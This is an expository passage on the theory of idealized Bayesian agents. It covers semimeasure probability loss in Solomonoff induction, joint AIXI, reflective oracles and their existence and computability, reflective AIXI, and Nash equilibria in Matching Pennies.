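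For some sequences of this kind, $M$'s probability for the repeated bit does not converge to 1. The missing probability goes to the possibility that the sequence ends, not to the wrong bit. $M$ allows this possibility because it is a semimeasure.

The proof constructs strings after which $M$ gives a probability close to 1 that no further bit follows. The procedure fixes a number $n$, starts with an empty string $z$, and approximates $M$ from below. Whenever the approximation gives one of the two one-bit continuations of $z$ a probability above $2^{-n}$, the procedure appends the opposite bit to $z$. Each extension rules out more than $2^{-n}$ of the total probability, so only finitely many can occur. After the last one, the procedure searches forever without output, and $M$ gives each continuation of $z$ a probability of at most $2^{-n}$.

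The string $z$ is much more probable than its continuations. A program can generate $z$ from $n$ alone, and writing $n$ takes about $2\log_2 n$ bits. For $n=1000$ this is 20 bits, so $M(z)$ is at least about $2^{-20}$, up to a constant factor that does not depend on $n$. The two continuations together have probability at most $2^{-999}$, so nearly all the probability after $z$ is on the sequence ending there.

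Lattimore and colleagues then join such strings, making each new one extreme enough to outweigh the effect of all the earlier ones. Finally, they write every bit twice, so the sequence obeys the copying rule. Any program that stops producing output partway through the original sequence can be converted into one that stops just before a repeated bit. At infinitely many repeated bits, $M$ therefore assigns at least a fixed fraction of its probability to there being no further output.

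Joint AIXI's history has actions in the odd positions and percepts in the even ones. Lost probability can affect an agent's decisions because the agent expects no further reward from a world that has ended.

This failure is connected to the second obstacle, computability. Kusum uses a comparison hypothesis that predicts the repeated bits by the copying rule and takes all other forecasts from the predictor itself, so the two do equally well on the unrestricted bits. If this hypothesis were in $M$'s class, dominance would keep the product of $M$'s forecasts for the repeated bits above a fixed positive number, and $M$ would learn the rule. But $M$'s forecasts are not lower semicomputable, and the theorem of Lattimore and colleagues shows that the comparison hypothesis can't be in the class. With a reflective oracle, the predictor's hypotheses can use its forecasts, and Kusum proves that the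 predictor then learns the copying rule however the other bits are chosen.

### Normalization

The lost probability goes to the possibility of no further output, so Solomonoff's normalization can restore it. Suppose $M$ assigns probability 0.30 to the correct bit, 0.01 to the wrong bit and 0.69 to no further output. Normalization divides each bit's probability by their sum, 0.31, so the correct bit gets about 0.97.

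Lattimore and colleagues prove that the normalized predictor learns every computable rule for selected bits, even if an adversary chooses all the others. A program must be able to decide, for any string, whether the rule applies and whether the string obeys it. Any program can then be stopped as soon as its output breaks the rule. The stopped program is a complete description of a finite string, including where it ends, whereas a program for the true sequence does not need to specify an end. The proof relies on a theorem by Steffen Lempp, Joseph Miller, Selwyn Ng and Dan Turetsky, unpublished in 2011, that along any infinite sequence the total weight of complete descriptions becomes negligible compared with the weight of programs whose output begins with the same string. So the wrong bit's share of the normalized probability tends to zero.

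Wyeth and Hutter apply this to joint AIXI. In any deterministic environment that keeps producing percepts, the normalized joint mixture's forecast for the next percept converges to certainty, whatever actions the agent takes. Normalization doesn't make the forecasts harder to compute, because both the original and the normalized ones are limit-computable.

This is less than AIXI's usual mixture provides. There is no bound on how long the learning takes, and convergence alone does not restore dominance. For example, forecasts of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on converge to 1, but the product of the first $n$ is $1/(n+1)$, which tends to zero. The result also doesn't cover random environments. Lattimore and colleagues listed that case as an open problem, and Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the theorem extends to it. Kusum proves a version for random rules with a reflective oracle, but leaves the question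 open for Solomonoff's ordinary predictor.

### Would joint AIXI choose the bad actions?

The failure in the copying world depends on a particular sequence of button presses, built with knowledge of the mixture to defeat it. Wyeth and Hutter consider such adversarial actions because joint AIXI's policy is not among its own hypotheses, and they have no useful guarantee about the actions it produces. They do not claim that joint AIXI would choose this sequence, and nobody has shown that it would.

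There is some reason to doubt that joint AIXI fails to learn in the copying world. If its presses follow any computable pattern, including one in which it eventually presses 1 every time, then the whole history is computable and the joint mixture learns it by Solomonoff's ordinary theorem. A sequence on which learning fails must therefore contain infinitely many 0s, so joint AIXI would have to keep forever choosing a press that earns nothing when a 1 would have earned a reward. This remains possible, since a mixture with bad forecasts may misjudge the buttons. But the negative result shows only that the general guarantee of learning is gone, not that the agent behaves badly.

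### The Heating Up game

The practical complaint about AIXI's dualism is that AIXI can't reason about the physical effects of its own computation. Soares, in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, illustrates this with the Heating Up game. An agent faces a box of ten prizes. It may take one, or it may try to crack the box open and take all ten, which requires a very long calculation to reverse a hash (a function that is easy to compute but hard to invert). The box has a thermometer and destroys itself and the prizes if the agent gets too hot. Soares argues that AIXI is not equipped to play this game because it does not represent the fact that hardware computes its choices and might heat up during a longer calculation.

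Wyeth thinks this is not a very good example. Any machine that could overheat would be running an approximation of AIXI, so the problem depends on what the approximation controls. If its actions include starting and stopping calculations, heat is an ordinary consequence of those actions, and the agent will learn about it from experience. If it has no control over how much the hardware calculates, the test is unfair, since none of its available actions would keep the machine cool. Even then, it could learn to predict that it will heat up in such situations. A reader commenting on the forum post that announced Soares's report, *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World Models* (So8res, 2015), made the related point that the computer could have heat sensors, whose readings would be part of the agent's observations.

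The reply holds for the game as Soares describes it, because heat reaches the agent through its percepts and AIXI can learn any computable relation between actions and percepts. Wyeth suggests a version that the reply doesn't cover, in which the heat makes the hardware carry out actions the agent did not intend. In a simpler case, which he credits to Samuel Alexander, a robot cleans up a nuclear disaster site where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. AIXI plans its future actions rather than predicting them, so it would keep going back into such a room, each time with a plan to "just behave properly".

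Joint AIXI has hypotheses under which the robot's actions become erratic in that room. But as Wyeth and Hutter define it, joint AIXI still plans by taking the best action at every future step, as if it controlled all of those steps. It could therefore correctly predict that it will act erratically in the room and still make plans that assume it won't.

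## How a reflective oracle answers a program that contradicts it

Joint AIXI's policy is not among its own hypotheses, and a stronger oracle with fixed answers does not solve this. Fallenstein and colleagues avoid the problem by letting the oracle answer some questions at random.

### The definition

A query to the oracle consists of a program $M$ and a threshold $p$, a fraction between 0 and 1. The program may flip coins and query the same oracle. Roughly, the oracle answers whether $M$ outputs 1 with probability greater than $p$.

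Let $P(M)$ be the probability that $M$ outputs 1 when it runs with the oracle, and let $O(M,p)$ be the probability that the oracle answers 1 to the query. Assume for now that $M$ always halts and outputs 0 or 1. The oracle is *reflective* if, for every such program and every threshold,

$$P(M)>p\;\Rightarrow\;O(M,p)=1,\qquad P(M)<p\;\Rightarrow\;O(M,p)=0.$$

When $P(M)=p$, the definition allows any value of $O(M,p)$ from 0 to 1. For a program that just flips a fair coin, the oracle always answers 1 at threshold 0.4 and always answers 0 at threshold 0.6. At threshold 0.5 it may give either answer or choose between them at random.

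Each call to the oracle is an independent random event, even when the question is the same, so the numbers $O(M,p)$ describe the oracle's behaviour completely. These numbers depend on one another, because $P(M)$ depends on the answers $M$ receives. It therefore isn't obvious that any oracle can satisfy all the conditions at once.

### The liar program

Let $M$ be a program that queries the oracle about itself at threshold 1/2 and outputs the opposite of the answer. (By Kleene's theorem, a program can refer to its own text.) Let $x$ be the probability that the oracle answers 1. $M$ outputs 1 exactly when the answer is 0, so $P(M)=1-x$.

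If $1-x$ were above 1/2, the oracle would have to answer 1 every time. Then $x$ would be 1 and the program would never output 1, which is a contradiction. If $1-x$ were below 1/2, the oracle would have to answer 0 every time and the program would always output 1, again a contradiction. So $1-x=1/2$. The oracle answers 1 half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, and both conditions hold.

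So although the definition lets the oracle answer 1 with any probability at equality, only one probability is consistent with the liar program. At threshold 0.3, the same reasoning gives $1-x=0.3$, so the oracle must answer 1 with probability 0.7, and the program outputs 1 with probability 0.3. In general, a liar program at threshold $p$ outputs 1 with probability $p$.

The inverting world discussed earlier works the same way. Suppose a predictor knows it is in such a world and uses the oracle to forecast the next symbol, while the world sends the oracle the same query and outputs the opposite of the answer. The world's output is then a series of fair coin flips, and the correct forecast is 1/2. Separate calls are independent, so someone who guesses the next symbol by making his own call is right half the time. He would always be wrong if both calls returned the same random bit.

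A program that asks about thresholds on either side of 1/2 can still get a random answer. Suppose a program asks whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above 0.49 and whether it is above 0.51, then outputs 0 if both answers are 1 and outputs 1 otherwise. If the probability were above 0.51, both answers would always be 1 and the program would always output 0. If the probability were below 0.51, the answer at 0.51 would always be 0 and the program would always output 1. The probability is therefore 0.51, and the oracle answers the query at 0.51 randomly, returning 1 with probability 0.49.

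The oracle's probabilities need not be fractions. If a program asks about itself at 1/2 twice and outputs 1 only when both answers are 0, consistency requires $(1-x)^2=1/2$, so $x$ is about 0.293. (Logical induction, a computable method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, treats such paradoxes similarly.)

### Why such an oracle exists

The existence proof looks for a *fixed point*, an oracle whose answers are among those the definition allows when programs use that same oracle. The liar at threshold 1/2 illustrates the idea. For each possible $x$, consider which answers the definition allows:

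- If $x$ is below 1/2, the program outputs 1 more than half the time, so the oracle must answer 1.
- If $x$ is above 1/2, the oracle must answer 0.
- If $x$ is exactly 1/2, every answer probability from 0 to 1 is allowed.

On a graph, this is a horizontal line at height 1, a vertical drop at $x=1/2$, and a horizontal line at height 0. A consistent oracle corresponds to a point where this graph meets the diagonal, which is at $x=1/2$.

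The proof needs the set of allowed answers to be convex, which here means that it has no gaps. Letting the oracle answer randomly at equality meets this condition. If it could only give a fixed yes or no there, only the two ends of the vertical drop would remain, and the diagonal would pass between them.

It also needs a form of continuity. For some programs, a small change in the oracle's probabilities only slightly changes the program's probability of outputting 1. If this probability is strictly above the threshold, it stays above it after a small enough change, so the required answer is still 1. The required answer can only jump where the probability equals the threshold, and there the definition allows every answer.

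When a program may run forever, a small change in the oracle's probabilities can cause a jump in the program's chance of outputting 1. For example, a program might repeat a query until the answer is 1 and then output 1. It eventually outputs 1 if the oracle has any positive probability of answering 1, however small, but it never outputs anything if that probability is zero.

Fallenstein and colleagues handle this by giving each program a second number, $e(M)$, which takes the place of its probability of outputting 1. This number only has to be consistent from one computation step to the next. If a program flips a fair coin, for example, its number must be the average of the numbers for its two possible next states. For the repeating program, this requires

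$$e=x\cdot 1+(1-x)\cdot e,$$

where $x$ is the probability that the oracle answers 1. If $x$ is positive, the only solution is $e=1$. If $x$ is zero, any $e$ is a solution, so the allowed values again fill the gap at the jump.

An oracle together with these numbers is an infinite list of values between 0 and 1. Shizuo Kakutani proved a fixed-point theorem for finitely many dimensions, and Ky Fan's extension of it to infinitely many guarantees that some list is consistent with itself. Induction on the number of steps shows that, for such a list, $e(M)$ is at least the probability that $M$ outputs 1 and at most the probability that it does not output 0. If $M$ always halts with output 0 or 1, the two bounds are equal.

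Game theory gives a more elementary proof for finite sets of queries whose programs make a limited number of calls and ask only questions within the set. Fallenstein and colleagues assign each query a player who chooses 0 or 1. The payoff is $p$ for choosing 0 and averages $P(M)$ for choosing 1. In a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing strategy alone, the player chooses 1 if $P(M)$ is above $p$ and 0 if it is below, and may choose at random if the two are equal. These are the conditions for a reflective oracle. Additional players supply independent copies of each choice, so a program can make several calls. A single liar query requires three players. Any algorithm for finding Nash equilibria can therefore find the oracle's answers to these queries.

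### Programs that may never produce an output

AIXI-style agents need an oracle that also handles programs that may run forever. These programs usually take the history so far as input and output the next bit. Suppose that on some input a program outputs 1 with probability 0.30, outputs 0 with probability 0.01, and runs forever with probability 0.69. In the previous section, normalizing these numbers gave 1 a probability of about 0.97.

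A reflective oracle may assign the missing 0.69 differently. For each program and input, there must be a number $q$ such that the oracle always answers 1 at thresholds below $q$ and 0 at thresholds above it. In this example, $q$ can be anywhere from 0.30 to 0.99, inclusive. The *completion* of the program outputs 1 with probability $q$ and 0 with probability $1-q$. A program that always outputs either 0 or 1 has no missing probability, so $q$ equals its actual probability of outputting 1.

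A program can find $q$ by binary search. It first asks about the threshold 1/2. If the answer is 1, $q$ is at least 1/2 and the next threshold is 3/4. If the answer is 0, $q$ is at most 1/2 and the next threshold is 1/4. Ten queries determine $q$ to within about a thousandth. If a threshold equals $q$, the answer may be random, but the search still converges to $q$. For example, if $q=1/2$ and the first answer is 1, all later answers are 0, and the search approaches 1/2 from above.

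The liar program cannot use this search to contradict the oracle. Any finite number of queries gives an interval that contains $q$, but does not determine whether $q$ is exactly 1/2 or very slightly less.

A program can also draw a bit from the completion. It chooses a random number between 0 and 1, one binary digit at a time, and continues the search for $q$ until it has determined which is larger. It outputs 1 if the random number is below $q$ and 0 otherwise. This procedure halts with probability one. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) uses it to show that the completion of any program is itself the output of a program with the same oracle, so filling in the missing probability doesn't require a stronger one.

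### Variants of the definition

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) uses a looser definition. Under it, the oracle in the example above may answer at random at every threshold from 0.30 to 0.99, so there may be no single $q$, and two binary searches can end at different numbers. The completed probability is then the average of these results. Wyeth and colleagues return to a single $q$ because the looser definition is hard to extend to programs with more than two possible outputs, where each output has its own $q$ and these values must add up to 1.

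An earlier version of the oracle answered questions about whole strings of output. The forum post *Single-bit reflective oracles are enough* explains why this is unnecessary. If each hypothesis is a program that reads the bits so far and outputs only the next one, single-bit queries give the probability of each next bit, and multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of any string. A comment on the post adds that the first reflective version of Solomonoff induction to use this idea required prior weights that a program can calculate to any chosen accuracy. This excludes the usual weights $2^{-K}$, which are only lower semicomputable, but the construction by Leike and colleagues allows them.

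Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues object in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) that completion assigns missing probability arbitrarily. A program that never outputs anything contributes nothing to Solomonoff's mixture, but with a reflective oracle it can contribute any forecast. This doesn't prevent learning. Completion never lowers the probability of an output, so the true hypothesis keeps its weight and the usual convergence theorem still applies. But early forecasts may depend on choices unrelated to simplicity or evidence.

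An alternative oracle answers questions only about one particular mixture over programs that use this same oracle. Missing probability contributes nothing to the mixture. However, all agents that use the oracle must share one prior, and a program must set a limit on its oracle calls for the next bit before making any of them. This rules out optimal planning over an infinite horizon, which an ordinary reflective oracle allows.

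### Approximating a reflective oracle

The fixed-point proof doesn't show how to construct the oracle or how hard its answers are to compute. Leike and colleagues prove that at least one reflective oracle is limit-computable, by describing a program whose guesses converge to the oracle's answers.

Their program lists all queries in a fixed order. At stage $k$ it considers only the first $k$ queries and assigns each a multiple of $2^{-k}$ as the probability that the oracle answers 1. They call this assignment a *partial oracle*.

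To test a partial oracle, the program runs every machine that appears in these $k$ queries for $k$ steps. When a machine makes one of the $k$ queries, it receives each answer with the assigned probability minus $2^{-k-1}$, and otherwise stops without output. It also stops if it makes any other query. If the partial oracle is close to a true reflective oracle, these restrictions can only lower the probability of each output. So if a machine still outputs 1 with probability above its threshold, the assigned value must be 1. If it still outputs 0 with probability above one minus the threshold, the assigned value must be 0. A partial oracle that violates either rule fails, and the program can check this in finite time.

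If the liar at threshold 0.3 needs at most ten steps and its query is among the first ten, then at stage 10 the test rules out every value more than 1/2048 away from 0.7. The only multiple of 1/1024 that passes is 717/1024, or about 0.7002. At stage 12 the value that passes is 2867/4096, or about 0.69995, and the values approach 0.7 as the stages continue.

From each partial oracle that passes, the program moves to one for the next stage that also passes and whose values differ from the previous ones by at most $2^{-k-1}$. If there is none, it goes back and makes a different choice. This can happen because a machine may not output anything in its first ten steps. Suppose a machine computes for a million steps and then outputs 1. Early on, the value 0 passes the test for this machine at threshold 1/2, but it fails once the test is long enough. By then the permitted adjustments are too small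 to reach 1, so the program must return to an early stage.

The search always has a partial oracle to choose, because rounding the answers of a reflective oracle gives one that passes at every stage. Each stage has finitely many partial oracles, so the program can change its choice there only finitely many times. The choices eventually settle on a sequence that converges to a reflective oracle.

Wyeth and colleagues add conditions to the test so that the result has a single $q$ for each output. The assigned values must not rise as the threshold rises, and for each machine, input and output, at most one threshold may have a value other than 0 or 1. Further conditions make the $q$ values for the different outputs add up to 1. With these changes, the construction works for any finite number of outputs.

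### Why no program can compute one

No program can compute a reflective oracle's answer probabilities to any chosen accuracy. Leike and colleagues note that a version of the liar argument proves this. If such a program existed, one could build a machine $T'$ that uses it to calculate $O(T',1/2)$ to within 1/3, without querying the oracle. $T'$ would output 0 if the result is above 1/2 and 1 otherwise.

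$T'$ is deterministic, so it always outputs 1 or always outputs 0. If it always outputs 1, reflectivity requires $O(T',1/2)=1$. The calculation then gives at least 2/3, so $T'$ outputs 0, a contradiction. If it always outputs 0, reflectivity requires $O(T',1/2)=0$. The calculation then gives at most 1/3, so $T'$ outputs 1, again a contradiction. The ordinary liar avoids this because its query returns a random bit, whereas a calculation of the oracle's probability returns a definite number.

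### Why being reflective does not solve the halting problem

Leike remarks that this may seem surprising, because a reflective oracle gives definite answers about what programs output. One could try to decide whether a program halts by writing a machine that runs the program and outputs 1 if it stops, then querying the oracle about that machine at threshold 1/2. If the program halts, the oracle must answer 1. But if the program runs forever, the machine never outputs anything and the oracle may give either answer. An answer of 0 therefore proves that the program never halts, but the oracle can answer 1 whether or not it halts.

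Leike and colleagues show that no other method works for all reflective oracles. Suppose there were a machine $T$ that, with any reflective oracle, outputs 1 with probability above 1/2 if a given program halts and below 1/2 if it does not. Since the probability is never exactly 1/2, the limit-computable oracle constructed above always gives a definite answer when queried about $T$ at threshold 1/2, and these answers solve the halting problem.

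A machine that can solve the halting problem can calculate any limit-computable number to a chosen accuracy. To get within 1/3, it checks for each guess whether a search for a later guess more than 1/3 away would ever halt. If the search would never halt, the current guess is within 1/3 of the limit. So one can build a machine that calculates, to within 1/3, the oracle's answer about that same machine at threshold 1/2, and then does the opposite. All the oracle's answers to this machine are definite, so its output isn't random, and the contradiction from the previous proof applies.

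This rules out a method that works for every reflective oracle, but some reflective oracles can solve the halting problem for ordinary programs. Wyeth and colleagues show that an oracle may complete a never-halting machine in any way, and that its other answers can always be chosen to fit. Let such a machine take the text of a program as input, and let the oracle set $q=1$ if that program halts and $q=0$ if it does not. Querying the oracle about this machine then solves the halting problem for ordinary programs. Like any oracle, this one still cannot solve the halting problem for programs that use it.

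### Many oracles and no standard one

The definition also allows more than one answer to other questions. For example, a program might ask the oracle whether the program itself outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, then output the oracle's answer. The oracle can satisfy the definition by always answering 1, always answering 0, or flipping a fair coin. Similarly, Fallenstein and colleagues show that for every Nash equilibrium of a finite game, some reflective oracle makes the agents play it.

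A hypothesis that uses the oracle therefore doesn't describe a definite world until someone chooses an oracle. Two agents may have the same prior over programs and the same decision rule, but expect different things because they use different oracles. For example, if a program repeats the oracle's answer, one agent might expect an endless run of 1s and the other an endless run of 0s.

The choice of oracle matters less for ordinary computable worlds. Wyeth and colleagues prove that any world whose probabilities a program can calculate without an oracle is in the hypothesis class for every reflective oracle. An agent that predicts with a mixture over its class therefore learns such a world whichever oracle it has, although its early forecasts may depend on the oracle. Wyeth and colleagues leave open whether any other worlds are in all of these classes.

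The choice of oracle can matter more than the choice of universal machine, which changes a predictor's error bound only by a constant. Suppose a world uses the special oracle described above to output the answers to the halting problem one after another. A predictor with that oracle has this world in its class, and its total loss on it stays below a fixed limit. A predictor with a limit-computable oracle cannot have this world in its class, and its total loss grows without limit. If that loss stayed bounded, the predictor's forecasts would eventually favour the correct answer every time, and one could use them to solve the halting problem.

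Limit-computability is a reason to prefer some reflective oracles to others, but it does not single one out. The search described above finds different oracles depending on the order in which it lists the queries and tries the partial oracles. Meulemans and colleagues do not know whether their alternative oracle is unique, even for a fixed prior.

So no existing result identifies one agent as *the* reflective version of AIXI. A theorem that holds for every reflective oracle applies to all the candidates, but what such an agent does may depend on how its oracle answers questions that the definition leaves open.

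Agents that have to predict one another also need to use the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical and find it hard to justify for real players. They consider it more reasonable for an agent that predicts itself, since the agent can use one oracle for its beliefs about both itself and its environment. They also speculate that members of a common culture might share something like an oracle.

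## Agents with a reflective oracle, alone and in games

With a reflective oracle, a Bayesian predictor can be one of the hypotheses in its own class. The class contains the completion of every program that reads a history, may query the oracle, and outputs the next symbol. Some of these programs run forever on some histories, but their completions always give probabilities that add up to 1. A program with the oracle can find these probabilities to any accuracy by binary search.

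### The mixture as one of its own hypotheses

The construction is simplest when a program can calculate the prior weights and they sum to 1. Fallenstein and colleagues describe a program that draws the next symbol from the mixture. It picks a hypothesis at random according to the prior weights and calculates the probability that hypothesis assigns to the history so far. It accepts the hypothesis with that probability and otherwise starts over. It then draws the next symbol from the accepted hypothesis.

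In the first section's example, the fair coin has weight 0.75, and the coin that shows 1 nine times in ten has weight 0.25. If the history is a single 1, an attempt picks and accepts the fair coin with probability 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375, and the biased coin with probability 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225. So 62.5 per cent of the accepted coins are fair, the weight Bayes' rule gives. The program outputs another 1 with probability 0.65, the same as the mixture's forecast.

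The fair-coin hypothesis gives every finite history positive probability, so with probability one some attempt succeeds and the program halts. The program uses only random choices and queries to the oracle, so it is one of the programs that make up the class. The mixture is therefore one of its own hypotheses. This last step fails with a halting oracle, as explained earlier.

The usual weights $2^{-K}$ meet neither condition and need a different construction. Wyeth and colleagues use a program $Q$ that refers to itself. On history $x$, it outputs the symbol $a$ with probability

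$$\sum_{\nu} w(\nu)\,\frac{\nu(x)}{\bar Q(x)}\,\nu(a\mid x),$$

where $\bar Q(x)$ is the probability that $Q$'s own completion gives to $x$. By Kleene's theorem, $Q$ can use its own text. It finds $\bar Q(x)$ by asking the oracle about $Q$ on shorter histories, so it never has to run a copy of itself. If the weights sum to 0.8, for example, $Q$ outputs nothing on the empty history with probability 0.2, and the oracle distributes this 0.2 among the symbols.

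Completion never lowers a probability, so multiplying the formula by $\bar Q(x)$ shows that $\bar Q$ gives the string $xa$ a probability of at least $\sum_\nu w(\nu)\,\nu(xa)$. Therefore $\bar Q$ dominates every hypothesis in the class. It also belongs to the class, because it is the completion of a program with the oracle. It may differ from the weighted sum, but the learning guarantees only require dominance.

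The class now includes the inverting world, which queries the oracle on whether the mixture's forecast for a 1 is above 1/2 and outputs the opposite of the result. Suppose the inverting hypothesis has weight 0.1 and all the others together forecast a 1 with probability 0.7. The mixture's forecast is then at least 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, so the oracle returns 1 and the world outputs 0. The mixture assigned this 0 a probability of 0.37, so the weight of the inverting hypothesis rises to 0.1/0.37, or about 0.27. If the other hypotheses again forecast a 1 with probability 0.7, the world outputs another 0 and the weight rises to about 0.55.

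At this point the forecast must be exactly 1/2. If it were higher, the inverting hypothesis would predict a 0 and bring the forecast down to about 0.31, and if it were lower, the hypothesis would predict a 1 and bring the forecast up to about 0.87. At 1/2, the oracle answers at random, returning 1 with probability 0.66. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that the forecasts converge to the true probabilities in every world that a program with the oracle can generate, including this one.

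### Choosing an action with one query

An agent also has to turn its forecasts into actions. In their paper on game theory, Fallenstein and colleagues use a world that pays \$20 for action 0 and \$15 for action 1. Let \$20 have a utility of 1 and \$15 a utility of 0.75. The agent could run the world program once with each action and compare the results, but if the world contains another agent that does the same, the two agents will simulate each other forever.

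The agent instead writes a comparison program $E$ and asks the oracle about it. If $u(a)$ is the utility of taking action $a$, then $E$ outputs 1 with probability

$$\frac{u(1)-u(0)+1}{2}=\frac{0.75-1+1}{2}=0.375.$$

The agent queries the oracle about $E$ at threshold 1/2 and takes the action whose number the oracle returns. Since 0.375 is below 1/2, the oracle returns 0, and the agent gets \$20.

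The same method works when the results of an action are random. Suppose action 1 pays \$20 or \$0 with equal probability, and \$0 has utility 0. Then $E$ runs the world once with each action and flips a coin whose bias depends on the two results. It outputs 1 with probability 1/2 when action 1 pays \$20 and never when it pays \$0, so its overall probability of outputting 1 is 0.25. In general, this probability is above 1/2 if action 1 has the higher expected utility and below 1/2 if action 0 does. With more than two actions, the agent compares the first two, then compares the winner with the third, and so on.

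If both actions are equally good, $E$ outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and the oracle may return either number without making the choice worse. Because of ties, the upper bound for AIXI's exactly optimal choices was one level higher than the bound for nearly optimal ones. A reflective oracle removes this difference, but the resulting policy may be random. Leike and colleagues point out that every environment also has a deterministic optimal policy, but typically no program with the oracle can compute it.

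*Reflective AIXI* combines this decision method with the mixture. Its hypotheses are programs that read the history of actions and percepts, plus any bits of the next percept already produced, and output the next bit. To compare two actions, the agent needs the expected reward after each if it acts optimally from then on. A program with the oracle can calculate this to any accuracy by planning far enough ahead. If each step's reward counts 0.9 times as much as the previous step's, rewards after the first hundred steps carry less than 0.003 per cent of the total weight. One query then compares the two actions exactly.

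Fallenstein and colleagues stated in 2015 that a program with the oracle can carry out this policy, and Leike and colleagues proved it a year later. An environment in the class can therefore contain a computer that runs reflective AIXI. In the earlier example of two robots in a room, the first robot now gives positive probability to the hypothesis that the second runs the same program. AIXI's guarantee about the reward from its own policy also holds for this larger class, which includes environments with such robots.

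This removes the second obstacle from the section on AIXI, that the agent's choices were harder to compute than anything in its hypotheses. The first obstacle remains, because the hypotheses still take the agent's own actions as inputs. The one-query method also needs the action to be an input, since it requires a world program in which someone has already marked where the agent's action goes, so that $E$ can try both actions there.

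### The requirement on physics

The world can contain such an agent only if the world's physics can use the agent's oracle. Fallenstein and colleagues assume that a probabilistic program with access to the same oracle can compute the laws of physics. They suggest imagining a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to a fixed rule, with the oracle as part of the rule.

Giving an agent a reflective oracle is a strong assumption, because no ordinary program can compute the oracle's answer probabilities. No computer in a world with ordinary computable laws can therefore work as a reflective oracle. Reflective AIXI can still learn about such a world from outside, because its class of possible worlds includes every ordinary computable one, but it can't be a machine in that world. The real world appears to have computable laws, since current physical theories are computable.

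Fallenstein and colleagues acknowledge in the slides for their talk that "the real world doesn't contain reflective oracles". They expect real predictors to remain uncertain about mathematical facts when predicting one another. They present reflective AIXI as a step towards a theory of how very intelligent systems reason about each other. The result shows that an ideal Bayesian agent need not be more powerful than its world, but it doesn't show how to build such an agent in the real world.

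### Hypotheses built from the predictor's own forecasts

In a 2026 fellowship report, Kusum, mentored by Wyeth and Aram Ebtekar, works out what a predictor gains from being in its own class. If a program can calculate a hypothesis's probabilities from the predictor's forecasts, the hypothesis is also in the class, because the program can get those forecasts from the oracle. (The program has to store each approximation it gets, because repeating the binary search may give a slightly different one.) By dominance, the hypothesis can outperform the predictor by at most a fixed number of bits, equal to the length of this program plus a constant.

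This is how the predictor learns the earlier copying rule. Kusum extends the result to rules that only limit a probability to a range. For example, a rule might require the probability of another 1 after a 1 to be between 0.6 and 0.8, but leave the probabilities after a 0 unrestricted. The comparison hypothesis takes the predictor's forecast and, if it is outside the range, moves it to the nearest end. A forecast of 0.5 becomes 0.6, while 0.7 stays the same.

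If the rule is true, the true probability is in the range, so every such move brings the forecast closer to that probability. The comparison hypothesis therefore predicts better than the predictor, on average, whenever the predictor's forecast is outside the range. But dominance limits its total advantage, so the predictor's forecasts must approach the range.

The expected sum of the squared distances between the predictor's forecasts and the range is at most 0.35(L + c), where L is the length in bits of a program that computes the limits and c is a constant that doesn't depend on the rule. If L + c is 100 bits, the expected number of forecasts more than 0.1 outside the range is at most about 3,500, however long the sequence runs. The process that generates the sequence doesn't have to be computable, as long as it obeys the rule.

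Kusum also proves that the predictor is calibrated on every sequence, even when its class leaves out the truth. Demski and Garrabrant had listed bad calibration as one of the failures of agents in that situation. Suppose the predictor kept forecasting 0.7 for a 1, but 1s appeared only 60 per cent of the time. A hypothesis that lowers each of these forecasts to 0.595 would gain about 0.03 bits per step on the predictor, or more than 300 bits after ten thousand steps. Its gain would eventually exceed any constant, which dominance rules out, so the miscalibration can't persist. The general proof covers any range of forecasts that the predictor uses often enough.

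All these results use hypotheses that can be calculated from the predictor's forecasts. Kusum also asks whether the forecasts are enough to calculate every hypothesis in the class. They are for one specially built predictor, but the question remains open for the standard one.

### Two programs that try to predict each other

An agent has the same difficulty modeling an opponent of equal power as it does modeling its own computer. MIRI's *New papers on reflective oracles and agents* mentions a game between two copies of AIXI as something that ordinary AIXI cannot model accurately.

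In Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second wins it if they differ. Fallenstein and colleagues suppose that both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power, and that each knows the other's source code and the exact state of the world.

If both players could predict each other correctly, no pair of choices would be possible. If both chose heads, the second player would have foreseen this and chosen tails. If the first chose heads and the second tails, the first would have foreseen that and also chosen tails. The other two pairs fail in the same way. Running the opponent's source code leads to the endless loop described earlier. Wyeth and colleagues compare this loop to a scene in *The Princess Bride* in which Vizzini tries to work out which of two cups is poisoned by considering what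 his opponent would expect him to think.

With a reflective oracle, each player can use the one-query method. Let heads be action 1, let a win have utility 1 and a loss utility 0, and let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the probabilities that the first and second player choose heads. The first player's expected utility is $s_2$ for heads and $1-s_2$ for tails, so his comparison program outputs 1 with probability

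$$\frac{s_2-(1-s_2)+1}{2}=s_2.$$

The second player wants the choices to differ, and the same calculation gives $1-s_1$ for his comparison program.

If $s_2$ were above 1/2, the oracle would always answer 1 to the first player, so $s_1$ would be 1. The second player's comparison program would then never output 1, so he would always choose tails and $s_2$ would be 0, a contradiction. If $s_2$ were below 1/2, the first player would always choose tails and the second would always choose heads, again a contradiction. So $s_2=1/2$, and the same argument gives $s_1=1/2$. The two players together form a liar program. Because calls to the oracle are independent, neither player can find out which answer the other received.

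The oracle's probabilities depend on the payoffs. If a match on tails is worth half as much to the first player as a match on heads, the second player must choose heads one third of the time, because the first player's two actions are equally good only at that frequency.

In the only Nash equilibrium of Matching Pennies, both players choose each action half the time. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that in any game of this kind, the players' choices form a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle satisfies its definition for their queries. Each player picks the best action in a world program that contains the other players, without aiming for an equilibrium, so game theory's usual list of players becomes unnecessary. For games with many steps, Leike and colleagues prove that there are strategies, computable with the oracle, that are all best responses to each other, even after moves that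 nobody would make.

### Kalai and Lehrer's problem

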